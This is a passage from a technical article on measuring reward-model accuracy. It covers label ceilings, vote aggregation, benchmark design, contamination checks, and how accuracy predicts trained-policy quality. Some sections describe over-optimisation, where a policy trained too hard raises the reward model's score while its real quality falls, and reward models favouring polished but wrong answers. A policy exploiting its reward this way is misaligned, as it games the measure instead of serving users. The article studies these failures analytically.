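On these pairs, the perfect model's average loss is 0.487, and any other set of margins gives a higher loss. Neither a loss of 0 nor an accuracy of 100% is a sensible target for labels like these.

The same perfect model would score 95% on a test set where every pair has a margin of 3, and 55% on one where every pair has a margin of 0.2. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use for judging a model unless the reader also knows how closely matched the responses were.

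### Majority labels

Some test sets use the majority choice of several people as the label. Suppose that 75% of people prefer one response, so that each voter has a 75% chance of choosing the popular side. Three voters all choose it with probability 0.75³, and exactly two of them do so with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25. The majority is therefore on the popular side

0.422 + 0.422 = 84%

of the time. With five voters, this rises to 90%. If people split evenly, no number of extra voters helps, and the majority remains a coin toss.

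Majority labels raise the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. On the three pairs above, a perfect model would match the majority of three voters 57%, 82% and 99% of the time, an average of 80%. If the collector also discarded every pair on which the voters disagreed, about half the pairs would remain, and the model would score 93% on them. The same model, judging the same kinds of responses, could score 74%, 80% or 93%, depending only on how the collector handled the votes.

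The higher figures are valid, but they measure something different. Accuracy on single labels estimates how often the model will match one person's choice, while accuracy on majority labels is closer to how often it finds the more popular response. The majority measure doesn't test whether the model can predict how many people would disagree. If 84% of people always want the concise answer, majority labels from a large enough vote would give a ceiling of 100%, even though 16% of people would disagree with them.

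### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

With several votes per pair, one can skip the bounds and average the larger vote share from each pair. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows that an average of this kind gives an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error if the shares are exact. But according to *Practical estimation*, only an oracle would know the exact shares.

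A small sample of votes makes people look more united than they are. Imagine pairs on which everyone chooses at random, so that the true ceiling is 50%. Three voters are unanimous a quarter of the time and split 2 to 1 otherwise, and the average larger share is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 66.7% = 75%.

Even ten votes per pair would give 62%. The agreement rate doesn't have this bias. Two people picked at random from the same groups of three voters agree 50% of the time, which is the true rate.

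Inoshita examined the problem in GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.41 labellers each. With the labels grouped into seven classes, different ways of correcting for the small samples gave ceilings from 61% to 74%. Across all the estimates, the share of one classifier's errors that no better model could remove ranged from 38% to 103%, which is impossible. After also allowing for careless labels, Inoshita claimed only that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

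The impossible figure means that the classifier's accuracy exceeded the estimated ceiling. Inoshita treats any clear case of this as a sign of a problem, not of superhuman accuracy. The ceiling estimate may be too low, the test labels may have leaked into training, or the ceiling and the accuracy may refer to different kinds of label.

Group votes can help to narrow the range for the summarisation data, where taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the other disagreements all came from evenly split pairs, voting would have made no difference. If people were equally divided on every pair, each person would take the popular side 83% of the time, the vote of three would do so 92% of the time, and the vote would match a researcher

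0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 78%

of the time. The observed 77% is much closer to this, which suggests a ceiling nearer 83% than 72%. The calculation assumes that researchers and labellers have the same preferences, so it's only a rough guide.

In the table, the vote of at least three other labellers matched a labeller's choice on the 1.3B model's summaries 74.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the reward model. No predictor can be more accurate than the ceiling, so the ceiling for these summaries is probably at least 74%. The reward model still had room to improve, even though it had passed the agreement rate of 68.6%.

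### When preferences run in a circle

A scalar reward model has a second limit, because it must put all the responses to a prompt in a single order. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people each have a consistent ranking but the group doesn't.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
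| 3 | A | B | C |

Two people out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A pairwise predictor, which reads both responses together, can choose the majority side every time and match 2/3 of the labels. A scalar model can't, because scores that put A above B and B above C must also put A above C. It gets two of the majorities right and one wrong, for an accuracy of

(2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 5/9, or about 56%.

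Training might not even produce that order. Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average share of wins. Here every response wins half of its comparisons, so all three would get the same score. If ties count as wrong, the model's accuracy would be 0%.

Fitting scores this way can lower accuracy even when the preferences don't form a circle. In the previous section's example, the fitted model ranked B above A, against the majority. It would match 67% of the labels, while the order A, B, C would match 73%.

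Researchers have long disagreed about whether individuals have circular preferences, but the example shows that a group can have them even if no individual does. The effect on measured accuracy depends on the test set. If each prompt has only one pair of responses, no circle can appear, and some set of scores can match the majority on every pair. If a tenth of the comparisons came from circles like the one above, the best scalar model would score about 1.1 percentage points lower than the best pairwise predictor.

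Munos and colleagues compared a pairwise model with a scalar model on the 2020 summarisation data. They trained both on 92,820 comparisons, starting each from a 3-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on labels that people had given with high confidence. The pairwise model peaked at about 78% accuracy and the scalar model at about 76%.

That difference is weak evidence that circles matter here. For circles to explain a 2-point difference, about 18% of the comparisons would have to come from circles with 2-to-1 majorities, which seems unlikely on a test set of confident choices. Reading the summaries side by side may just make small differences easier to spot. The prompts also differed, since the pairwise model's prompt began with an instruction to act as an expert and pick the better summary. Both figures are probably slightly too high, because they are the highest points on each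 model's test-set learning curve.

### Sampling error in one accuracy score

A test set is a sample, so a model's score on it would change somewhat with a different set of pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a score made up of right and wrong answers as

√( accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of pairs ).

For 75% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) = 1.37 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.7 points, or 72.3% to 77.7%. The interval would be ±8.5 points with 100 pairs and ±0.8 points with 10,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs.

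The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but in preference data they often aren't. A reward model that misunderstands a prompt may get most of the pairs from one ranking wrong. Errors can also be correlated across pairs judged by the same labeller. If a labeller likes short answers and the model scores long ones higher, the model will get many of that person's pairs wrong. When a few people supply most of the labels, as in Anthropic's dataset, the score depends partly on who those people are.

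Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly the results within each group vary together. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 250 prompts, four pairs each. If results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the interval widens from ±2.7 to ±3.7 points. If all four results were always the same, the test would effectively contain only 250 observations, and the interval would be ±5.4 points.

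In real tests of Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error by only 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, but tripled it on DROP, which has about 16. Grouping pairs by prompt does not account for the effect of shared labellers, so a collector with few labellers needs to allow for both shared prompts and shared labellers.

The ceiling has sampling error. For the news summaries, the highest possible ceiling is 79%, but lowering or raising the agreement rate by one standard error (4.3 points) changes it to 75% or 83%.

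## Choosing the test pairs and scoring the model

A confidence interval accounts for the chance variation between one set of pairs and another of the same kind. Using a different kind of pair can change the score much more. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a freely available reward model with 8 billion parameters, illustrates this because five research teams have reported scores for it on different tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists its results on several benchmarks, including the two halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether its scores reflect the style of answer a user wants. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks it against votes from Chatbot Arena.

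| Test | What decides the right answer | This model | Best in the same comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | correctness | 82.6% | 82.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| RMB, pairs | a language model's verdict | 81.2% | 81.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2, best of four | mostly correctness | 78.4% | 84.1% | Malik and colleagues |
| LegalRewardBench | written criteria and law students | 78.1% | 86.9% | *LegalRewardBench* |
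| PPE, correctness | correctness | 75.1% | 75.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| JudgeBench | correctness | 73.4% | 73.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| PPE, human votes | users' votes | 70.6% | 70.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| RMGAP, pairs | fit to the requested style | 70.0% | 70.0% | Zhou and Li |
| Chatbot Arena votes, four topics pooled | users' votes | 61.9% | 75.3% | Li and colleagues |

The same model scores from 62% to 83% depending on the test, so an accuracy figure such as 78% means little without the test's name. Rankings also change between tests. A sister model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, has the top score in the RewardBench 2 row but ranked 28th of 38 on *LegalRewardBench*, with 70.9%.

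Some of the scores reported as best are probably out of date. Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, but they took many of the competing models' scores from a 2025 paper, and the general-purpose models in their table are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The legal comparison, from October 2026, is more current. Claude Opus 4.7 scores highest at 86.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 85.0% and GPT-5.5 scores 83.7%, while the best model trained specifically to judge answers scores 78.3%. The top score on the original RewardBench at its release in March 2024, 81.5%, is now only of historical interest.

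### Held-out pairs or new ones

Held-out comparisons come from the same labellers, instructions and response sources as the training data, so accuracy on them measures how well a model has learned that dataset. It is only weak evidence of how the model would do on other data.

RewardBench includes about 17,000 pairs from four older datasets, 9,000 of them from the 2020 summarisation study. In Lambert and colleagues' 2024 results, the chat model Tulu 2 DPO 70B scored 88.9% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs but 52.8% on the older sets, barely better than guessing. UltraRM-13B, a conventional reward model, scored 81.9% on the reasoning pairs and 77.2% on the older sets.

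Li and colleagues compared the public Skywork model with a private one built by Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena. The private model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on more than 5 million human preferences. They tested both models on the same held-out pairs, all of which had a winner.

| Topic | Pairs | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
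| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert subjects | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Over all 891 pairs, Arena's model scores about 75% and the public one about 62%. That gap is far too large to be sampling error, although the 6-point gap on expert subjects could be. But Arena's model is four times the size of the public one and was presumably trained on votes from visitors to the same site. The comparison shows that it predicts those visitors' choices better, which is what Arena needs. A developer with different users would want to test both models on votes from its own users.

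Test sets that use votes from Chatbot Arena can still differ from one another. The public model scored 70.6% on the human half of PPE, which also uses these votes, but lower on the pairs from Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues selected their prompts by topic, mostly from a collection of expert questions, and their pairs may include answers that are closer in quality. Either difference could explain the lower score.

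### Votes or checkable answers

A benchmark builder can avoid the label ceiling by using pairs with a known right answer. The other half of PPE does this with five public tests, including MATH (competition problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks). It checks whether the reward model prefers correct model-written answers to incorrect ones. JudgeBench also focuses on objective correctness. If the answer keys contain no mistakes, a wrong choice on such pairs is an error rather than a difference of opinion, and a perfect judge could score 100%.

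These tests cover only what someone can check, so they don't measure whether people would enjoy a poem or find an explanation kind. RMB is broader, with 49 kinds of request based on prompts from WildChat conversations, but a language model supplied its labels.

Lambert and colleagues justified their use of verifiable pairs partly by saying that disagreement among labellers limits accuracy on older preference test sets to between 60% and 70%. They seem to have mistaken the labellers' agreement rate for the ceiling on accuracy. UltraRM averaged 77.2% on a group of datasets that includes the two they name.

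The kind of label a benchmark uses matters because different kinds may rank models differently. Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models and found a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But three of the 17 were deliberately bad models, trained on preferences with the labels flipped, and almost any test would put those at the bottom. Without those three, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is about 0.46.

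The remaining 14 models all scored between 59.5% and 63.5% on the human votes, so sampling error may hide some of the relationship. The two kinds of test clearly agree on which models are broken, but there is much less evidence that they agree on how to rank the good ones.

### Easy pairs and close ones

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, not counting the older datasets:

- **Chat (358 pairs)** mostly sets a strong model's answer against a much weaker one's.
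- **Chat Hard (456)** has closer pairs and trick questions.
- **Safety (740)** tests whether the model prefers refusals to dangerous requests, and answers to harmless requests that contain alarming words.
- **Reasoning (1,431)** sets correct mathematics or code against versions with errors.

Some of the chat pairs come from MT-Bench, a test whose answers already had ratings out of 10. Lambert and colleagues sorted these pairs into three levels by rating: 10 against 1, 9 against 2 to 5, and 7 or 8 against 5 or 6. A benchmark builder could raise or lower every model's score just by changing the share of pairs at each level.

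The source of the errors in the rejected answers also affects measured accuracy. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers from language models and also prompted models to include subtle mistakes. Reward models were worse at detecting the mistakes in the ordinary answers. A benchmark made only of planted errors would therefore overstate how well reward models detect the errors a policy makes on its own.

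Builders also remove pairs with doubtful labels. *LegalRewardBench* collected answers from about 30 models to mainly Chinese legal tasks, such as reciting a statute, predicting a sentence or drafting an indictment. Legal annotators wrote criteria for each task, and a rule or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers against them. In each pair, the chosen answer had to rank in the top half and score at least 10% higher than the rejected one. Five master's students in law then checked the pairs, and the benchmark kept the 1,331 on which a student agreed with the automatic choice.

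This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes cases where a lawyer and a language model would disagree. The test is therefore easier for a judge whose choices resemble Gemini's than it would be if the students had chosen alone.

Letting the model skip pairs has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues built a reward model that produces many possible scores for each response, so they could see when the scores of two responses overlapped. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, its accuracy was 80.8% on all pairs and 88.1% after they dropped the 30% where its preference was least certain. Skipping is useful if a person can judge the skipped pairs, but the resulting accuracy isn't comparable with that of a model that judged every pair.

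### Four candidates instead of two

In RewardBench 2, the model chooses among four responses instead of two, which lowers chance accuracy from 50% to 25% and makes a weak model easier to distinguish from a random one. This setup is also closer to best-of-n sampling, where a single overrated response can spoil the result.

To win an item, the right response must beat all three of the others. If a model gets each comparison right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it wins

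0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%

of the items. A model can therefore lose 17 points without judging any pair worse.

Errors usually aren't independent, because all three comparisons involve the same right response. If the model scores that response too low, it may rank several others above it. At 90% per pair, the best-of-four score could be as low as 70%, if no item contained more than one error, or as high as 90%, if every item with an error had three. The formula is inaccurate near chance, where it gives 0.5³ = 12.5%, although a random scorer picks the right response 25% of the time.

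RMGAP reports both pairwise and best-of-four accuracy. On it, the Skywork model had a pairwise accuracy of 70.0%. If its errors were independent, it would have scored 34% on best of four, but it scored 49.2%. Two models with the same pairwise accuracy can differ on best of four, depending on how their errors cluster, so neither score can replace the other.

The 1,865 items in RewardBench 2 fall into six domains. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users.

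| Domain | Items | How the team separated right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o and Claude had to agree on which answer was accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | a program checked a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | majority vote among models, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | written criteria and a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
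| Ties | 102 | manual check |

For the precise-instructions items, Malik and colleagues took all four answers from the same model. Otherwise, a strong model's answer that broke the instruction might be compared with a weak model's answer that followed it, and reasonable people could prefer either. These items were the hardest in the 2025 results. The overall leader scored 66.3% on them, compared with 98.4% on Focus.

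### Ties

Most tests drop pairs without a clear winner, as Li and colleagues did with the Arena votes. This simplifies scoring, but the result then applies only to requests on which people have a preference. In a double-blind check of 5% of the legal pairs, agreement between annotators was 79.2% with ties included and 83.9% without them.

RewardBench 2 keeps ties and tests them directly. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above any wrong answer without strongly favouring one. Suppose a model gives these scores:

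- red 3.0, green 2.6 and blue 1.9, all correct
- brown 1.2 and pink 0.4, both wrong

Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so the model passes the first part of the test. To pass the second part, the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one must be larger than the gap between the right answers. The model fails because blue is only 0.7 above brown, the highest wrong answer, while red is 1.1 above blue. Training on these scores would push a policy harder from blue to red than from brown to blue, and the policy might learn to answer "red" every time. The domain's score combines both parts, so it reflects the size of these gaps, which ordinary accuracy ignores.

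Ties can also occur when a judge rates each answer separately. Malik and colleagues had language models rate answers from 1 to 10 and gave partial credit for ties. If the right answer shared the top rating, the judge got one point divided by the number of answers with that rating, so a two-way tie earned half a point and a four-way tie earned a quarter. A judge that gave all four answers an 8 would therefore score 25%, the same as guessing, whereas the strict rule for pairs would give it 0%.

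The team also tried showing generative judges all four answers together, and reported whichever method gave the higher score. This gives the judges a small advantage over scalar reward models, which were scored only once, because the better of two noisy results tends to be too high.

### Swapping the order

For judges that see both responses together, swapping the order can also measure how much position affects their choices. A judge might recognise the better response in 70% of pairs and pick whichever comes first in the rest. It would score 100% if the test always put the chosen response first, and 70% if the chosen response always came second. With random positions, it would be expected to score the average, 85%. The 30-point difference is the share of pairs it decided by position.

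Reporting only the average accuracy hides position bias. Two judges can both score 85% when one has no position bias and the other decides nearly a third of pairs by position. Showing each pair in one random order, without swapping, also gives 85% on average, but it adds random variation to the score and doesn't reveal the bias. Four responses have 24 possible orders, but four runs are enough to put the right response in each position once.

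The rest of the judge's prompt can matter even more. Giving judges a reference answer for each legal question raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 86.9% to 91.8% and Qwen3-14B's from 77.8% to 86.1%. Asking judges to write their own criteria first made little difference to most, but Kimi-K2.5's score fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. A generative judge's score therefore depends on the prompt and the set of pairs as well as the model.

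### Averaging the subsets

Most benchmarks combine several subsets into one score, and the weights can decide which model wins. The 2024 RewardBench score is the unweighted average of five sections, including one for the older datasets. On this measure, Starling-RM-7B-alpha beats Zephyr-7B-alpha by 74.7% to 73.6%. If the older datasets are excluded and each of the 2,985 main pairs counts equally, Zephyr wins by 80.9% to 76.1%. Nearly half of those pairs test reasoning, where Zephyr did much better.

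RewardBench 2 also gives each domain the same weight, so one of its 102 Ties items counts almost five times as much as one of its 495 Focus items. Weighting domains equally makes sense if they test equally important skills. Weighting pairs equally makes sense if the mix of pairs matches real use, which is rarely true of a benchmark. A developer who knows what users ask for can get a more useful score by reweighting the subset scores to match.

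### When the right answer depends on the user

The benchmarks described so far treat one response to a prompt as better for everyone, or several as equally good. RMGAP tests whether a reward model ranks the same responses differently when the prompt calls for a different style. For each of 1,097 tasks, Zhou and Li had language models write four answers in clearly different styles, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail. They then had models write a prompt to suit each answer. One item has several explanations of armed robbery. The reward model should score the short, formal one highest when the prompt requests a precise legal definition, and the chatty one highest when the prompt requests help with a safety workshop for teenagers.

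Every answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers the same way each time, getting each pair right under one prompt and wrong under another. It would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on best of four, and favoring long or polished answers in general wouldn't raise either score.

The two DPO-trained models in the main results score 54% and 55% on pairs, close to that floor. This suggests that the rewards they assign depend mostly on the answers and little on what the user asked for. Even the highest score, 70.0%, leaves a lot of room for improvement.

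Each prompt also comes in two reworded versions, and Zhou and Li counted how often a model ranked all four answers identically under all three wordings. The Skywork model did so 58.0% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model that wrote out a full ranking, had a pairwise accuracy of 69.8%, almost as high as Skywork's, but its rankings stayed the same only 16.3% of the time. The measure is strict, because it counts a swap between two nearly equal answers as a failure, but it detects instability that pairwise accuracy misses.

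Language models wrote RMGAP's answers and prompts and did most of the checking. People inspected a random 20% of the data. Each label marks the answer that a model designed the prompt to suit, and a real user might choose a different one.

### Length and polish

Reward models can score well by favouring answers that look good. In the original RewardBench (2024), Starling-RM-7B-alpha scored 98.0% on Chat but 43.5% on Chat Hard, where many of the rejected answers are well written but respond to a slightly different question. The margin of error on Chat Hard's 456 pairs is about 4.5 points, so the model did worse than chance there. It had learned some sign of quality that identifies the better answer when a strong model's answer is paired with a weak model's, but tends to favour the wrong one when both answers are fluent.

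RM-Bench tests for bias toward longer or more elaborate answers by reusing RewardBench's prompts with responses that vary in length and style and differ subtly in content. A model with this bias will lose points when the wrong answer is longer or more elaborate than the right one.

A simpler check is to score a rule that always picks the longer response, as the 2020 summarisation paper did. This would be useful for the legal pairs, where the chosen answers are on average a third longer than the rejected ones, and nearly twice as long in tasks that require a decision. Better legal answers may need to be longer, but the higher the rule scores, the weaker a judge's accuracy is as evidence that it understands the law.

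### Test prompts seen in training

A reward model may also score well because its training data contained the test prompts or close copies. Benchmark builders can search for overlaps, and Malik and colleagues found none between their prompts and twenty widely used evaluations. PPE's correctness pairs are more likely to have this problem because they come from public tests that many training sets may include.

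A lower score on a new benchmark doesn't show that the old one leaked. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but the change from two candidates to four could account for that. One of the team's models fell from 85.9% to 68.0%. If its errors in comparing the correct answer with each of the other three were independent, the added candidates alone would have lowered its score to about 63%.

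Changing only the training data is more informative. Malik and colleagues did this by training reward models from the same starting model, with the same settings, on two collections of comparisons. Tulu has about 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o. Skywork has 80,000, selected from existing datasets to build models that do well on existing benchmarks.

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE, votes | PPE, correctness |
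|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 78.8% | 60.0% | 66.9% | 63.5% | 60.8% |
| Skywork | 87.1% | 65.8% | 66.1% | 61.0% | 59.5% |

The Skywork data added 8 points on RewardBench, while scores on three other tests fell slightly. Leaked prompts could explain this pattern, but they can't easily explain the gain on RewardBench 2, whose prompts are mostly new. Training on the data seems to improve particular skills that both benchmarks test. In a related comparison, the best Skywork-trained model scored 93.7% on Focus and the best Tulu-trained model scored 71.3%, but the Skywork-trained model was 11 points worse on factual questions. Both benchmarks build Focus-type items in much the same way. A new benchmark built like an old one can therefore have some of the same bias even if no prompts have leaked.

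Li and colleagues looked for leaks by searching for unlikely correct answers, such as a weak model solving a very hard question. They estimated the ability of 18 language models and the difficulty of each question, then used these to estimate each model's chance of answering each question correctly. To test the method, they changed between 0.5% and 5% of the results from wrong to right. Using estimates made before the changes, the method ranked an altered result as more suspicious than an unaltered one more than 99.5% of the time. It did less well when the estimates included the altered results.

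The same calculation could work for reward models, with pairs in place of questions, but a surprising success isn't proof of a leak. In one flagged result, GPT-4.1 correctly continued the sequence 2, 11, 23, 51, 119, although the method had estimated only a 4% chance of success. The question had four options, so a random guess would have been right 25% of the time.

### Responses from the same family

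Many reward models start from a language model that also writes some of the test responses. To see whether this matters, Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and compared how reward models from different families ranked them, which didn't require knowing which answers were better. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen models each ranked their own family's answers higher than the other reward models did. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it held when the researchers separated the models by training data.

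*LegalRewardBench* used a different test and found no such preference. For pairs that included a judge's own answer, it compared how often the judge chose that answer with how often the label did. Every judge listed chose its own answers less often than the labels did.

However, ordinary mistakes would produce a negative result too. Suppose the labels favour a strong model's answers 80% of the time, and the model judges 87% of pairs correctly whoever wrote the answers. It would pick its own

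0.80 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.13 = 72%

of the time, 8 points less than the labels, without any bias against itself. A judge with a real preference for its own answers could still come out below zero. Comparing several judges on the same answers avoids this problem, so the evidence for a small family preference is stronger than the evidence against it. Malik and colleagues drew the responses in RewardBench 2 from 20 models, partly so that no one family of reward models would have much of an advantage.

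## Checking whether higher accuracy gives a better trained model

A reward model's benchmark score can at best predict how good a policy trained with it will be. The direct check is to train the policy and have people, or a substitute for them, judge it. This requires a training run for every reward model, and when a policy turns out badly, it can be hard to tell whether the reward model or the training method caused the problem. Several teams have run this check, and their results range from a strong link between accuracy and policy quality to almost none.

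### Training too hard

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers against one reward model to different degrees, then had labellers compare the results with the Reddit authors' own summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labellers rated the summaries well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores rose as the summaries got worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Every run used the same reward model, so its accuracy on held-out comparisons was the same whether the summariser got better or worse.

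The penalty for drifting from the starting model controls how hard the training pushes. For a post x and a summary y, the policy earns

r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes that summary, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a summary 100 times more likely, the logarithm is 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the summary loses 0.46 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own output is the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. The penalty also discourages the policy from settling on a single way of answering.

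Part of the problem is that the policy's output becomes less like the text the reward model learned from. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, call such a reward model "stale". Developers can retrain it on the policy's latest output, but this is slow. Lee and colleagues instead replaced the reward model with a language model that rated each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. They compared the resulting policy with one trained using a reward model that had learned from the same language model's labels. People preferred the first policy's summaries 60% of the time.

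Later experiments measured the rise and fall more precisely by using a large reward model as the ground truth. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality first grows with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then used the smaller models for best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true quality that each one reached.

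The peak rose roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both describe very slow growth. Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit in a simplified setting where true quality follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller term in the minimum sets the limit, so increasing K stops helping once it exceeds what the data can support.

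Suppose p is 1%. With 600 comparisons, the data term is log(13) = 2.6. In best-of-n sampling, K is conventionally log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 2.6 when n is about 34. Drawing more candidates than that cannot raise the limit above 2.3σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising at 4.2σ, when n is about 16,000. Five hundred times as much data less than doubles the possible gain, although it makes much heavier optimisation worthwhile. These results come from a simulated ground truth, and the researchers have not yet tested them with human preferences or a fully trained policy.

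### When the less accurate model trains the better policy

Lee and colleagues also compared policies trained with two kinds of reward model, one that learned from human labels and one that learned from labels produced by a language model, PaLM 2. When people compared the two policies directly, they chose the one trained with AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful chat, neither of which differs significantly from an even split. The policies did about equally well even though the reward model trained on AI labels probably matches held-out human choices less often, since it learned to predict PaLM 2's labels rather than people's.

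In a test of harmless chat, people judged 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model. The human labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who often disagreed with the researchers. A reward model that predicts such labels well may therefore not be the best one for training a policy to avoid harm.

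WildReward, the model trained on users' reactions, is a clearer example of a reversal because its accuracy is known on several benchmarks. The table compares its larger version with ArmoRM (covered in a later section), a reward model built on named criteria.

| Test | ArmoRM | WildReward |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.4% | 86.0% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 71.5% | 78.4% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 55.8% | 69.7% |
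| PPE, human votes | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| PPE, correctness | 60.6% | 65.6% |
| JudgeBench | 59.7% | 66.0% |

Peng and colleagues used each kind of reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama model generated eight responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair for DPO training. The starting model averaged 58.1 on six tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and writing. Training with ArmoRM raised the average to 60.4, while training with WildReward raised it to 62.6.

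A developer who chose between the two reward models by RewardBench would have picked the one that gave the worse trained model, while using any other row in the table would have led to the better choice. The case is therefore evidence against relying on RewardBench, but only weak evidence against accuracy in general. It is also a single comparison, so the order of the two reward models could be due to chance.

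### Ten reward models, each taken as the truth

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment that doesn't rely on one pair. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations. The reward models and the policies all started from the same language model, Llama-3-instruct-8B.

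For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

share of gain = (quality after training with the copy − starting quality) / (quality after training with the truth − starting quality).

The ground-truth model scores all three policies. If the starting policy scores 1, training with the ground-truth model raises the score to 3, and training with the copy raises it to 2, then training with the copy achieves half of the possible gain.

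The researchers tested the scores with best-of-n sampling and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning method, which they ran without a KL penalty. On 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, the rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and its share of the gain was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

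Wen and colleagues also tested how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate copy. They ranked the copies by the results each one gave and scored the pick as the reciprocal of its rank, so first place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and third as 1/3. The average score was 0.633 for best-of-n and 0.517 for PPO, compared with 0.314 for picking one of nine copies at random. Choosing by accuracy is therefore much better than guessing, but it often misses the copy that gives the best results.

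A simple model of random error helps explain why accuracy works fairly well for best-of-n. Suppose a score is the true quality plus noise, and both follow bell curves. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π,

and best-of-n sampling achieves a share ρ of the gain that a perfect reward model would give.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation with true quality | Gain from best of 16, in standard deviations |
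|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 |

In this model, a developer needs to know only the accuracy, and quality never falls as n grows. The decline in the summarisation study must therefore come from a different kind of error, one that is especially common among the highest-scoring responses. Wen and colleagues made a similar bell-curve calculation and also found that real reward models with similar accuracy differed in how much they over-optimised.

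They then changed the test pairs to see which kind best predicted training results. Using only responses from the policy's own starting model made little difference. The correlation fell to 0.644 for best-of-n and rose to 0.648 for PPO. The quality of the responses mattered more. Best-of-n results were easiest to predict from pairs of a middling response and a poor one, while PPO results were easiest to predict from pairs of a very good response and a middling one. PPO moves the policy further, so by the end of training the reward model is mostly judging good responses, and mistakes on those responses harm training most.

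The correlation also depended on the subject of the prompts. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, the outcome had a correlation of 0.610 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, but only 0.244 with accuracy on code pairs. For PPO, the mathematics outcome had a correlation of only 0.145 even with accuracy on mathematics pairs. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO because they all change the same policy.

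The most practical finding is that tests with more responses per prompt predicted policy quality better, even when the total number of test items or the labelling budget stayed the same. Several ranked responses show whether a reward model can order the range of answers a policy might give, whereas a single pair tests only one comparison within that range.

### What the benchmarks' own training experiments found

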